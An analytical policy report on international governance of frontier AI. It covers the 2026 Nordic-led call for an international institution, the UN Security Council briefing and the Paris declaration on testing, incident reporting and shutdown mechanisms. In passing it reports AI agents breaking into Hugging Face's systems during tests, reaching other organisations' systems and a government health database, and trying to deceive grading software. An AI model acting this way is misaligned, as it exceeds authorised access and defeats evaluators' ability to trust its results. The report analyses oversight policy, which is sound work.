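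It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company can drop a rule it set for itself when a competitor gets ahead. Only a government can require companies to test, and the leaders do not promise to pass laws that would do so. They also do not specify who decides whether evaluators are qualified or what access is sufficient. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product will learn much less than one who can test the model without its safeguards and read the records of what it did.

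The request also leaves out internal testing, which is when the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke in. A rule requiring testing before release would not have stopped them. To address that danger, a rule would have to cover how companies isolate models under test and what they allow models to do internally.

Støre came closer to this in his interview with NTB, saying that companies needed internal controls and inspections, as well as a way to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm. The published text does not mention internal inspection or a duty to stop, although a company could include both in its safety protocol.

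### What governments should do

Under the second request, governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

Some of this work has started among the call's backers. They include six of the ten members of the international network of testing institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Commission (for the EU), France, Kenya and Singapore. Their institutes already write joint guidance on testing, though it hardly covers AI agents yet.

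Shared incident reporting would be newer, and the July break-in at Hugging Face shows what governments would have to agree on. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert. The next day it established that its agents were behind the attack, and on 21 July it told the public. This disclosure was quick but voluntary. METR and Redwood Research did not publish their account of how the agents had worked together until 26 August. A reporting system would need a definition of a serious incident, a deadline, an office to receive reports and a minimum level of detail. It would also need rules on what governments may pass on, because others could use a full report to repeat the attack.

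The promise of access for all regions is partly an answer to the complaint that rich countries write the rules on AI. The leaders add that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they offer no money for evaluation in poorer countries.

### The institution that UN members should explore

The third request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

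The wording is cautious. A government could satisfy the call to explore an institution by holding a few meetings and then deciding against one. The reference to existing mechanisms also lets a sceptical government argue that the UN's panel and the network of testing institutes could together do the work. The institution would "enable" verification, which could mean carrying out inspections or only publishing methods for others to use.

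Other versions of the request are stronger. In the Finnish launch statement, Stubb encourages UN members to act so that the world has international bodies, in the plural, with these abilities. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduces a summary by NTB in which the institution summons states that cross agreed limits, which would make it something like a tribunal. In the published text, the states meet because a model has become dangerous enough, whether or not any government has done anything wrong.

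Støre compares AI with nuclear technology, which can produce power or destroy cities, and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a body whose controls have made the world safer. But when NTB asked who should take the matter forward, he said it was too early to choose between the UN and a more regional approach. He also mentioned the G7, where France was working on ideas, because an agreement there would include the United States.

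The leaders do not explain how any of the three tasks would work. The July break-in is a useful test case for each task.

#### Setting standards

A standards body needs a subject, experts who understand it and a procedure for adopting standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization has all three for aircraft. Standards for frontier AI might cover how to test for a dangerous ability, how to isolate a model during a test, how to protect it from theft or what to include in an incident report.

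A few companies hold most of the knowledge needed to write the standards. The body would have to hire people from those companies or get regular access to their methods, and its staff would need protection from company influence. It would also have to revise the standards often, because a standard written for chatbots that answer questions would hardly have applied to 1,200 agents passing messages to each other.

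The leaders leave open whether the standards would be voluntary or binding, and whether they would apply to states or directly to companies. Most international standards reach companies through national law. In that case, a standard would bind American developers only if the United States adopted it or they had to meet it to sell elsewhere. The leaders also do not say whether members would adopt standards by consensus or by vote. Consensus would let one government with a large AI industry block a strict rule, while a majority vote might produce rules that the same government ignored.

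#### Verification

Verification is the most demanding task, because outsiders have to see things that a company or state would rather keep private. They first need a rule and a declaration against which to check compliance. A developer might have to declare which large models it is training, where it is training them, which tests it has run and their results. The call contains no such reporting duty.

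Evaluators would then need access to the model. To find out the most dangerous things it can do, they would have to test it without its usual safeguards, as OpenAI did, and with the tools an agent would have. They would need enough computing power to run long tests and enough time before release for the results to make a difference. They would also have to check that good results were real, because the agents in the OpenAI tests were trying to deceive the grading software and a score alone would have been poor evidence.

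To establish how a company behaved, evaluators need records as well as access to the finished model. METR and Redwood Research had data on the July incident, but their review covered a limited period, and there was too much material for them to identify everything the agents had done. An international team would face the same difficulty at several companies at once. It would need its own software for searching the records and a rule requiring companies to keep them.

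It is unclear who would do this work. The body could employ its own inspectors, as the IAEA does, or it could approve national testing institutes or private evaluators and accept their findings. The second approach would be cheaper and would fit the word "enable", but governments would have to trust each other's evaluators. The United States seems very unlikely to accept a Chinese institute's assurance about a Chinese model, or China an American institute's assurance about an American one, without some way to repeat the tests.

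Inspectors also need a legal right to enter data centres, and only the state where a data centre is located can order its owner to admit them. The leading developers are in the United States and China, so an institution made up of the current signatories could not inspect them without their consent or that of their governments. The leaders do not discuss this problem, how inspectors would protect trade secrets, or what would happen if a company failed a check.

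#### Convening states

An automatic meeting depends on the other two tasks, though it sounds like the easiest of the three. Somebody has to set the capability thresholds, which is a kind of standard-setting, and somebody has to establish that a model has crossed one, which requires testing and access.

AI companies already have thresholds of a sort. According to Perspektif, they voluntarily committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to define the dangers they considered unacceptable and to keep risks below those levels. Each company chose its own thresholds, but states would need common definitions precise enough for two teams of evaluators to reach the same answer. Stubb has named three dangers that worry him: biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents, and AI-controlled weapons that kill. The first two would suit a threshold, because evaluators can test how much a model helps with a biological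 weapon or how far it gets in a cyberattack. The third depends mainly on how armies use a system.

Whether the July incident would have triggered a meeting depends on how the threshold is defined. A threshold based on what happened, such as unauthorised access to another company's systems, clearly would have triggered one, but a threshold based on the results of planned tests might not have, because the agents broke in while the test was still running. Developers would also need to be obliged to notify the institution. Otherwise, states would have learned about the break-in only when it became public on 21 July.

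The call does not settle who would attend, how soon they would meet or what they could decide. Governments can already meet after an incident. The UN Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face on 23 September, two days after the launch. A permanent institution would add a meeting that no government had to request and no powerful member could easily prevent. This would be useful only if the states attending had reliable information and the developer's own government took part.

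### Who signed and who did not

The original text has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two because both its president and its prime minister signed.

| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Norway (Jonas Gahr Støre), Finland (Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo), Denmark (Mette Frederiksen), Iceland (Kristrún Frostadóttir), Estonia (Kristen Michal), Latvia (Edgars Rinkēvičs) |
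| Rest of Europe | Germany (Friedrich Merz), Ireland (Micheál Martin), Moldova (Maia Sandu), the Netherlands (Rob Jetten), Spain (Pedro Sánchez), European Commission (Ursula von der Leyen) |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain (Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani), Kazakhstan (Kassym-Jomart Tokayev), Türkiye (Hakan Fidan), United Arab Emirates (Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan) |
| Africa | Kenya (William Ruto), South Africa (Cyril Ramaphosa) |
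| Asia-Pacific | Australia (Anthony Albanese), Singapore (Lawrence Wong) |
| North America | Canada (Mark Carney) |

News reports give other totals. The Future of Life Institute's statement refers to 22 countries, which is the number of leaders. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries plus the Commission in the version the Dutch government published on 22 September. Either another state had joined overnight or this total counts Finland twice, once for each of its two leaders.

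In the most recent count, which Perspektif took from the Norwegian government's updated list on 25 September, 26 countries and the European Commission had joined the call. France joined on 23 September, and later reports also name Austria. The total may have grown since, because the call remains open to leaders of other countries.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to Stanciuc. Even with France, the group lacks the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. Britain's absence is surprising because it coordinates the network of testing institutes, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plans for a global agreement. Italy and Poland had not signed by 25 September either. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, which does not commit the EU's member states, and only eight of the 27 signed separately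 at the launch.

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI in Britain in November 2023. They and other governments accepted that managing the risks of advanced models required international cooperation, but the declaration did not propose an institution with verification powers.

Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed both the September call and the WAICO agreement. The two are compatible, because WAICO mainly offers help with adopting AI and the call is about controlling the most dangerous models. No Latin American country signed the call at its launch, although four had signed the WAICO agreement in July.

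### Why governments supported it

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, presented the call as a way for middle-sized countries to have more influence over the response to AI. He also wanted the United States and China to agree a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to keep humans in control. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) notes that he was travelling to campaign for an Australian seat on the UN Security Council, so he had another reason to be seen leading on a global problem. His proposal for a pact also implies that the middle powers cannot do the central part of the job, which depends on the United States and China.

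Canada was supportive but modest about its own role. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government was working with partners towards "regulation on AI safety and reliability". When reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, he turned to domestic policy, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Carney had recently discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators and issues non-binding recommendations. If Carney has something similar in mind, it would be easier to set up than an inspectorate but would have less power than the institution in the call.

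The Dutch signature fits the government's existing policy. On 3 July, three ministers sent parliament an international AI strategy, which the Dutch government (2026) described as a plan to work with other countries towards a "safe, fair and responsible AI transition". In the strategy, the government says international agreements are necessary to manage risks such as the misuse of advanced models, according to NL Digital Government. It also aims to make the Netherlands more competitive and less dependent on other countries for AI.

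When a radio presenter asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he conceded that it was a fair question. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. This is a reasonable argument for trying, but it is not evidence that companies or their home governments will respond.

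### Objections from two sides

Norwegian academics criticised the call for having no force. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the broadcaster NRK that it contained no treaty, no obligation and no possible sanctions. He called it a promise to want to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) also reports Goodwin's complaint that Europe is once again regulating when it should be innovating more. Goodwin accepts that such appeals may help in the long run, but points out that the race between companies is happening now.

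Langford is right about the law, and Støre has not claimed otherwise. Many treaties began with political statements of this kind, though many other statements produced no treaty. Goodwin's point about American companies is too strong. European governments cannot direct research in California, but they can set conditions for selling the resulting products in Europe.

The Future of Life Institute built its own proposal around that kind of power. In the statement of 24 September, its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for action at the UN that week but said that the situation was too urgent for anything except practical measures. He wanted every country to do four things immediately:

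- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that systems are controllable and safe before developing them and again before releasing them;
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement;
- exclude companies from the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

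The institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the September call four days later. He argued for pressing companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately. The leaders' text does not mention self-improvement, licences or liability.

Speed is a strong argument for acting nationally, because a parliament can pass a licensing law without waiting for other states, whereas a new treaty organisation usually takes years to set up. Signatories such as Germany, Canada and Australia are also large enough markets to matter to companies, particularly if they act together with the rest of the EU. Governments that believe their own warnings could therefore pass national laws as well as sign an appeal.

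But some of Aguirre's measures need the developer's home government to act. A German licence can control what a company sells in Germany but cannot easily control what it trains in the United States, and recursive self-improvement happens inside the company before there is a product to sell. Germany could threaten to exclude a company that used AI to build its successors, but to find out whether it was doing so, officials would need inspections or trustworthy reports, which the proposed institution might provide. A country that acted alone might also lose access to useful models while development continued elsewhere.

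National laws and an international body therefore complement each other more than the disagreement suggests. Licensing could begin first and give companies a reason to accept inspection. With a common inspectorate, governments would not each need to run their own. There is no public sign that any signatory has replied to the institute.

### What has happened since the launch

Norway and Finland have kept working on the call, mostly outside the UN. On 28 October, Stubb and Støre issued a joint statement on how to follow it up, published in the Norwegian government's *News and press releases*.

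On 6 November, Micaelsen told Nordic and Baltic ministers in Copenhagen that the safety of the most advanced models would be Norway's top priority when it chairs their cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway intends to use the role to follow up the call. This gives the subject a regular place on the agenda of a group whose members work together closely. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic states, all except Sweden and Lithuania, signed the call at the launch. As a small ministerial forum, the group can prepare a proposal for an institution but cannot create a global one.

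Three days later, Finland joined the Paris declaration, in which governments and companies promised to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These promises overlap with the September call's first two requests. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that Stubb took part by video. Carney's office published the text the same day (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The institution is up to the UN's 193 member states, and the 26 known signatories are fewer than one in seven.

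## What other governments and organisations said about a new body, at the UN and elsewhere

Two days after the September call launched, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The permanent members disagreed about what to do next. France asked for a global governance mechanism but did not describe one, and China invited more states to join WAICO. Russia wanted each state to choose its own controls, Britain talked about what governments should require of companies, and the United States opposed global governance of AI. In the General Assembly that week, most speakers raised AI, but far fewer governments had asked for a new institution.

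### Why the Security Council took up frontier AI

France called the meeting as the Council's president for September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI models belonged on its agenda. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

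France had sounded more relaxed a year earlier, when South Korea held a Council debate on AI. According to the UN summary, the French delegate praised AI as "the major technological revolution of our century" and pointed to the Global Partnership on AI, a forum France had launched with Canada. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said then that the only way forward was "resilience".

The incidents of summer 2026 help to explain the change. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, by the company's count. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) also notes that OpenAI confirmed its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during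 tests. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

The choice of forum matters because the Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can use Chapter VII of the UN Charter to bind every member state without waiting for ratifications. It used this power in 1991 to create a commission to inspect Iraq's weapons programmes, and in 2004 to order all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle use the same power to make states require incident reports from AI developers, or to send inspectors.

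Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and two of them, the United States and Russia, objected to moving control of AI above the national level. The September meeting was a briefing, where members normally make statements without adopting anything.

### What Bengio and the company heads asked for

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel on AI, briefed the Council before its members spoke. So did three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The table sorts their requests, most of them as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

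| Request | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Better reporting or disclosure of AI incidents | All four |
| Common standards for measuring or testing frontier models | Altman, Amodei |
| Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments | Amodei |
| An agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei |
| Secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities and threats | Altman |
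| Compulsory sharing of full records of what agents did | Delangue |
| Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Bengio |
| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio |

According to Xinhua, none of the four asked for a new organisation by name. Several of their requests would still need a permanent office to carry them out. Incident reporting, which all four wanted, is probably the easiest place to start.

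Nuclear safety offers a precedent for incident reporting. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention that took effect within weeks. It obliges them to notify the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, when an accident could spread radiation across borders. Nuclear regulators also rate accidents on a common seven-level scale, similar to the system Altman requested for classifying AI incidents. The convention gave new work to an existing agency, the IAEA, but AI has no equivalent. States could ask the network of testing institutes to receive reports, but China and most developing countries do not belong to it.

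Altman and Delangue disagreed about who should see the information. Altman wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure. Delangue wanted companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so people around the world could learn from them. He said the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers, a few companies or a few countries have much better systems than everyone else.

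A closed system protects details that would help someone repeat an attack, but someone has to decide which governments and experts can see them. A Chinese or Russian official might not get access to a system run mainly by Western states. Publishing traces openly would avoid disputes over access and help small countries that have no testing institute, but it could also expose weaknesses before the victims had repaired them. A reporting body could circulate urgent details to a small group first and publish a fuller record later, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

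Each man's position also suits his company. Hugging Face hosts open models, so wider sharing helps its business. Delangue told the Council that more open-source AI would spread capabilities and control. OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed. These interests do not make either argument wrong, but states would have to weigh both without relying only on the companies' advice.

*Amodei's proposals* come closest to the institution described in the September call. He wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier models themselves and check whether others were keeping their promises. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as the one on biological weapons.

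That example shows how little a ban can achieve without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method, including with AI. But it has no inspectors, and talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. An AI agreement would therefore add most if it covered what the convention leaves out, for example by requiring developers to test whether their models help people make a biological weapon. This would need common tests and someone to check the results, so the agreement would soon become broader.

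Bengio made the most demanding request, a licensing system for frontier AI. Licensing lets a regulator refuse permission, a power no international body has over AI companies today. National regulators could issue the licences, in which case an international body might only need to agree the conditions. The UN's scientific Panel may not prescribe policy in its reports, so the request is best read as Bengio's own rather than the Panel's.

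Bengio also challenged the companies' claim that competition forces them to move fast. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He is right in the sense that no law compels a company to train a larger model. But a company that slows down alone may only let a rival take the lead, and this is the best argument for an outside body that can confirm that the others have slowed down too. Altman partly agreed with Bengio, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe, but he did not say who would judge that evidence.

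*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, 2026) reported warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Amodei named a version of this as one of his two main risks, saying that capabilities might accelerate beyond developers' ability to control them. Incident reports would be of limited use against this because they describe what has already gone wrong. Testing during development would be more useful, but it would require access to companies, which the September call leaves undefined.

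### Governments that backed a new body

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate, whereas only five delegations had done so four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Mentioning AI doesn't necessarily mean supporting a new institution, because a leader can raise the subject to ask for investment, warn about jobs or object to foreign control.

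Signatures are a better measure. 37 countries had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, and 26 had signed the September call by 25 September. Three had signed both, so at most about 60 countries, fewer than a third of the UN's members, had signed either one.

Finland and France were among the governments that went furthest. Aguirre noted that Presidents Alexander Stubb and Emmanuel Macron both pressed for stronger controls in New York on 22 September. Stronger controls do not necessarily require a new body, but Finland had co-written the September call and France joined it on 23 September, so both governments officially support exploring an institution.

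At the Security Council that same day, Barrot said AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN framework, strengthen safeguards and establish a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. "Mechanism" is a looser term than "institution" and could mean an organisation with inspectors or just a procedure for consulting after an incident. Barrot was clear that the work belongs at the UN, a question Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had left open.

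Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, three of the Council's ten elected members, had also signed the September call at its launch. With France, at least four of the Council's 15 members wanted the UN to explore an institution. Pakistan, another elected member, had signed the WAICO agreement, as had China and Russia. These signatures are official positions, regardless of what each delegate emphasised in the chamber.

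Albanese has suggested a non-proliferation pact, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has discussed a "technology stability" board. Both ideas may develop into proposals, but neither has the standing of a text that several governments have signed.

### China's support for both the UN and WAICO

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He also promoted WAICO as the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join, according to another Xinhua report. No state had yet ratified WAICO's agreement.

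Fu had already said on 31 July, two weeks after the signing ceremony in Shanghai, that China would use the "broad platform of the United Nations" for major questions about the future of AI governance (China Daily, 2026).

China can hold both positions if WAICO does practical work and the UN makes the rules. Fu blurred that division in his speech by calling for states to coordinate their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The WAICO agreement describes one of the organisation's functions in almost the same terms. He then called for a global governance framework with broad support. If WAICO's members agreed common positions first, they could bring them to the UN as a bloc. This would be legitimate, since the G7 and the EU do the same, but it would make WAICO more than a source of training and technical help.

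Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and said that no country should have to choose sides. He argued that such groups would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, creating security risks. His criticism is partly aimed at American restrictions on technology, but it also applies to an AI institution founded only by Western countries. Such an institution could agree strict rules more quickly, perhaps through the G7, but it would have no way to check Chinese developers, and China could dismiss its standards as rules written by competitors.

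On safety, Fu wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He said humans must always keep the final decision over military uses. He did not propose inspections or thresholds for frontier models. China may see no contradiction here, because it treats unequal access to AI as a danger comparable to its misuse. But for a government worried mainly about loss of control, his proposals leave that problem to national regulators.

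In a statement issued in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, which includes China, also called for global AI governance with the UN at its core. They did not ask for a separate organisation. China proposed WAICO less than three weeks later.

BRICS governments have since taken different positions. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa have signed the WAICO agreement. India did not sign it in July. South Africa also signed the September call, as did the United Arab Emirates. The BRICS statement is therefore weak evidence of support for WAICO, even though several members favour it, or of opposition to a stronger body.

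### Governments that wanted national controls or common rules

Apart from the United States, Russia made the clearest argument to the Council against international oversight. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said states should decide nationally which controls are needed. The deputy ambassador also said international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments, Xinhua reported.

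Each of these conditions would limit a new body. National control rules out an inspectorate with its own authority. A consensus requirement would let any state block a standard. A strictly intergovernmental process would reduce the role of companies and independent researchers, who hold most of the technical knowledge and whose evidence had taken up the first part of the meeting.

Russia's signature on the WAICO agreement is consistent with this position, because WAICO cannot inspect anyone. The Russian argument has some merit, because governments already have the police, courts and regulators that a new organisation would lack. Its weakness is that AI agents can attack systems in other countries. Australia could not have prevented the intrusion into its health database by regulating Australian developers, because the agent belonged to an American company.

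Britain's foreign secretary instead told the Council that governments must ensure that AI is safe, make AI companies transparent and prepare better for accidents, and that AI's large benefits depend on regulation. Xinhua's short summary of the speech does not mention a new institution.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had used his first speech to the General Assembly the previous evening to promote global AI rules through the G20 group of the world's largest economies, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president rejects such rules. The G20 has an advantage over the group behind the September call because both the United States and China are members. But it has no treaty or permanent secretariat, so governments or another organisation would still need to check that members followed any rules agreed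 there.

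## France's Paris declaration and Britain's plan for a G20 agreement

France and Britain are seeking agreement on common testing and incident reporting without first founding an institution to run them. Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris declaration, and by the next day nine governments and at least nine AI companies had signed it. On 30 November, Burnham said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Both plans could produce results sooner than a treaty, but they rely on promises that no international body would check.

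### The Paris meeting

The meeting took place at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, in person or by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft president Brad Smith, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose government did not sign.

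Afterwards, Macron wrote on X that everyone had made commitments on three priorities. This was an exaggeration, since the American government took part without signing. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the priorities as independent public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

Macron's post did not mention an institution. In September, his foreign minister had asked the Security Council for a global mechanism to govern AI, and France had joined the September call. France has not withdrawn either position, but since the Paris meeting Macron has emphasized what each government and company should do.

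On 10 November, he also presented a declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed it, far more than signed the declaration on frontier models.

### Who signed the Paris declaration

Reports disagree about the number of signatories because governments published different lists.

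| | List on the Canadian prime minister's website, 9 November | List on the Dutch government's website, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | The same companies without Sakana AI |

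The Prime Minister of Canada said the declaration was open to new endorsements and the list was being updated, which probably explains the three extra states. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is therefore the better source for which governments endorsed it. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation, so the number of companies is either nine or ten. Four research and policy groups also backed the text, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

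All six states on the first list had already signed the September call. Japan and Britain, both G7 members, had not signed that call for a new institution at its launch, but they supported the Paris text, which does not include one. Germany and the European Commission signed the September call but are on neither Paris list.

In February 2025, the British government refused to sign the declaration of an earlier Paris summit, partly because the document lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Britain did sign the November 2026 text, which is more practical about testing but hardly clearer about who should govern AI internationally.

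Google, Meta and China did not sign. Google's absence is a serious gap because the company is a leading frontier developer and does much of its AI research in London.

The published texts also differ by one important word, "verification". In the Canadian copy, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list. However, none of the three commitments that follow uses the word, and the signatories do not say who would verify what.

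### Common tests and published results

The signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods that keep up with the models' abilities. They want it to focus on misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also want to test for dangers from models that act with growing autonomy or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

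They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. This would be a real improvement if it happened, because companies now choose many of their own tests and present the results in their own way, so an outsider often cannot tell which of two models is more dangerous. The G7's reporting framework does not produce comparable test results.

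The signatories do not say who would decide what counts as sensitive, or whether governments would get a confidential version of anything withheld. This matters because a company could reasonably refuse to publish in full some of the tests most useful to governments, such as whether a model can help to make a biological weapon. The signatories also do not name a host for the repository, an opening date or a source of funding.

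For the technical work, they look to the existing International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They say such networks can help make test methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions.

Only four of the nine states (Canada, France, Japan and Britain) belong to that network individually. Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU, while Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone are outside it. The United States is a member of the network but has not signed the declaration. The network cannot simply become the declaration's technical office, because some members have not accepted the declaration and some signatories have no say in the network's work.

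### What developers promised

The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life. National authorities would set or recognise those standards and oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators.

This adds little where a national authority has no standards for frontier models. The signatories also do not say whose standards apply when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another. An American developer could follow American rules during training and French or Japanese rules only to sell in those markets, which is roughly the legal position already.

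Developers, for their part, promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that gives evaluators little access now could claim to be keeping this promise without changing anything. Six of the governments that had asked for mandatory testing in the September call accepted this weaker wording in Paris, where they needed the companies' signatures.

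#### Shutdown mechanisms

The declaration is stronger on shutdown than the September call. Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The September call did not cover internal testing, during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

But OpenAI could already shut those agents down, and did so after a security alert. The larger problem was that nobody noticed soon enough. The developers' language on monitoring is weaker. They "recognize the importance" of watching for new capabilities in real time, attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and protecting internal researchers who report problems. The declaration also specifies no event or test result that would oblige a company to shut a model down.

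The words "within their control" matter for open-weight models because anyone can download and run them, and a developer cannot switch off other people's copies. The developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They promise no specific response and want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs release open-weight models and Hugging Face hosts them, so a stricter declaration might have had fewer signatories.

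Governments recognise that the law needs to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but they do not commit to passing such a law.

### Incident reports and a possible "cooperation mechanism"

The signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and to share timely information about serious ones, including cases where people lose control of an AI system. Information would pass between companies and governments, among governments, and among companies. Including companies as signatories has a practical advantage, because a treaty between states would not by itself get rival companies to warn each other.

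They also want to share "precursor signals" of serious harm. One example would be a model that tries and fails to escape its test environment. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

The declaration comes closest to proposing an institution when the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They mention a mechanism only in connection with reporting, and it could be a permanent office or just a list of contacts and a common form. The leaders behind the September call wanted UN members to explore an institution, while the Paris signatories have yet to decide whether they need any mechanism at all. They set no deadline for deciding and put nobody in charge of the question.

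One reason they give for cooperating is that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is true but a weak argument against a new institution, because the governments that want one expect it to work with national regulators and companies.

Governments made one firm promise that requires no international mechanism, which is to give whistleblowers, including company employees, secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could be important for incident reporting, because staff may know about incidents their employer would prefer to keep quiet.

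### Does the declaration have any force?

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc, who adds that the companies promised shutdown switches and outside testing without any shared limits on risk.

Without shared limits, better testing may not change what companies do. Two developers could run the same test, publish the same alarming result and reach opposite decisions about releasing their models. The companies have had their own thresholds since the 2024 Seoul summit, which the signatories cite as a foundation for their work, but the Paris text does not make those thresholds consistent.

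A supporter could reasonably reply that governments cannot agree on an acceptable level of danger until evaluators can measure it in the same way, and that the proposed framework might make this possible. But the signatories did not commit to setting limits afterwards.

CeSIA is right that the declaration itself contains no penalty. The EU can still enforce its AI Act against companies that sell in Europe, whether or not they signed in Paris. Elsewhere, a company that broke a promise would mainly risk its reputation. There is no public sign that the French government or the companies have answered CeSIA.

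### How Burnham arrived at the Manchester Compact

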